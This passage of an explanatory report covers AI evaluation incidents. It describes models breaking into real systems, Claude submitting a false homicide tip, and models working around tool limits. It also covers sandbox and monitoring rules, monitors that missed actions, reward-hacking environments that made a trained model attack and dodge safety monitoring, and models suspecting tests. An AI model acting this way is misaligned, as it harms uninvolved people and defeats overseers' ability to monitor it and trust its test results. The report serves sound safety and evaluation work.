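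The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name, and Anthropic at first found this encouraging. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance of a stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). If the chances for each set are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

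Having a way to give up made a large difference. The internal research model had lost its intended target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In reruns, Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four steps of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command in its original test and tried to use it after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session and also broke into a stranger's system.

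These experiments have limits. A rerun starts from a transcript that may already be full of attacks, so the model may partly be continuing that pattern. Anthropic also used language models to classify the answers. It trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual rates.

### The false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed a set of cases that it considers much less severe than the break-ins. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

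In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

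CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip, and the police had not known about it. In September, Anthropic had said its search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. The false tip is consistent with that statement, but it shows that a search for severe cases can leave out things the people affected would want to know.

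An ordinary sandbox would not have helped, because the task required real web pages and anyone can submit a form on them. A proxy that let Claude read pages but not send anything could have blocked the tip, but it would also have ruled out many of the example tasks Anthropic wanted Claude to perform.

Anthropic describes most of the October cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. The false tip fits this description poorly, because Claude had been told to carry out tasks on real pages and nothing about the form blocked it.

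### New rules for tests

Anthropic paused its outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the July discoveries, and briefly paused its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now requires several protections from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and says it follows the same rules.

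By default, a cybersecurity test must run in a sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

Before a test begins, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must check that the task is solvable, since a model that cannot reach its target may look for another target.

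The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions. It should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If somebody has connected the wrong network, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and may mislead the model. An instruction at the start of a long session may not be enough, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted systems immediately before an action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original session lasted more than 1,800 actions.

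The last requirement is continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later checks on the incident transcripts, it reliably caught the behavior.

Other monitors did less well. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that session looked like a normal exercise. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

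With the internal research model, however, the same monitor depended on the reasoning, because the model had noted the harm there. The agents' reasoning at OpenAI also revealed what they were doing. Developers would therefore benefit from running one monitor with access to the reasoning and one without.

These rules still allowed some tests to use the internet if the testers could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds. In October Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the change covers all of the company's internal tests.

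### The cost to realism

Testers use real or realistic surroundings because they want to know what a model will do after release. Going offline is a fairly small drawback for tests of hacking skill, because testers can build a whole company network inside the sandbox, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, and the model still has to break in. It is a bigger drawback for tests of how a model treats real websites, strangers and forms, because testers must then imitate those too.

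A poor simulation can change the behavior that a test is meant to measure. Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents, using another model to simulate the internet and everyone on it.

| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severely harmful action in an impossible capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox during a coding or operations task | 59% | 15% | 0% |
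| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the first two scenarios. But whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag task, it had already said, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Messages from supposed people, for instance, sometimes read like a language model's writing. It is therefore unclear whether the 31% and 33% rates reflect a willingness to harm real people or a correct guess that no real people were involved. Anthropic also warns that the model running the scenario tries to provoke bad behavior, which probably inflates the rates.

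Even so, the offline rule is justified in tests where developers have removed a model's safeguards and asked it to attack something. An offline test is less realistic and leaves the developer less certain of the answer, but a realistic test that goes wrong can harm companies that never agreed to take part. The case for live access is stronger when the task is harmless and a person can approve each form before the model submits it, although needing that approval limits the number of tests.

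### Flawed training environments

The models' willingness to attack is a separate problem from containment. Anthropic suspects that it comes partly from the tasks and sandboxes the company uses for reinforcement learning, which it calls environments. As with leaked answers, training can reinforce cheating if an environment rewards it or leaves no honest way to solve the task.

The company had already seen signs of this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and reviewed the whole collection. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken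 tasks and misconfiguration, and returned those to use only after fixing them.

Human reviewers dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so the flagged environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The 10% figure covers several kinds of problem, so it does not show how many environments rewarded cheating.

To find out how such environments can affect a model, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of them. Models had cheated in some of these during real training runs, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating. Anthropic then put the trained model through simulated incidents in which another language model supplied the result of every command. For comparison, it ran the same simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several public Claude models.

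The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to try repeatedly to get around safety monitoring, and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the comparison models behaved as badly. In the simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the trained model attacked in 38% of runs, while no production model attacked. Anthropic found no evidence that the trained model was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seemed to be pursuing a high score on its current task.

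This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long attacks. It is weaker evidence of how much a normal training run is affected. All 80 environments were open to cheating, a far higher concentration than in Anthropic's usual mix, and the experiment did not establish how few would be enough. The simulated attacks were deliberately easy, so they measured the model's willingness rather than its skill. Because the surroundings were fake, it is uncertain how the model would treat a real company.

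The experiment also does not establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on. But Anthropic did find one decision that probably made the problem worse. It had prepared some environments with deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such environments scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

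### Better scores and more suspicion

In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could easily reach credentials and files it was not supposed to use. Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the sandbox was weak, the low figure probably reflects restraint more than a lack of ability.

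But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. In UK AISI's own test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's sandbox. If a model does something similar, its test results may not show users how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

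The effect can be large. If a model suspects a test in a fraction s of cases, then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose s is 0.96 and the measured rate is 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, all the misbehavior comes from the other 4% of cases, where the rate is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. If it misbehaves only when it is suspicious, the rate in that 4% is zero. The measured rate alone is consistent with both possibilities and everything in between. The two figures come from different tests, so this calculation illustrates the problem and is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

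There are reasons to think the true figure is well below 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in Anthropic's test, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it voiced suspicion less often. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

Suspecting a test can even make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated, apparently because it thought nobody could get hurt. A model has a reason to be careful if it expects to be graded on good conduct, but it may feel free to attack if it thinks it is playing a hacking game. Developers would have to know which it believes before they could correct its score for suspicion.

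One partial remedy is to count only the cases in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test. In UK AISI's test that would leave about one case in 25, so testers would need many more runs. They would also have to assume that a model writes down what it suspects, which may be wrong. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. The tool's output can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. If the result is right, though, a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.
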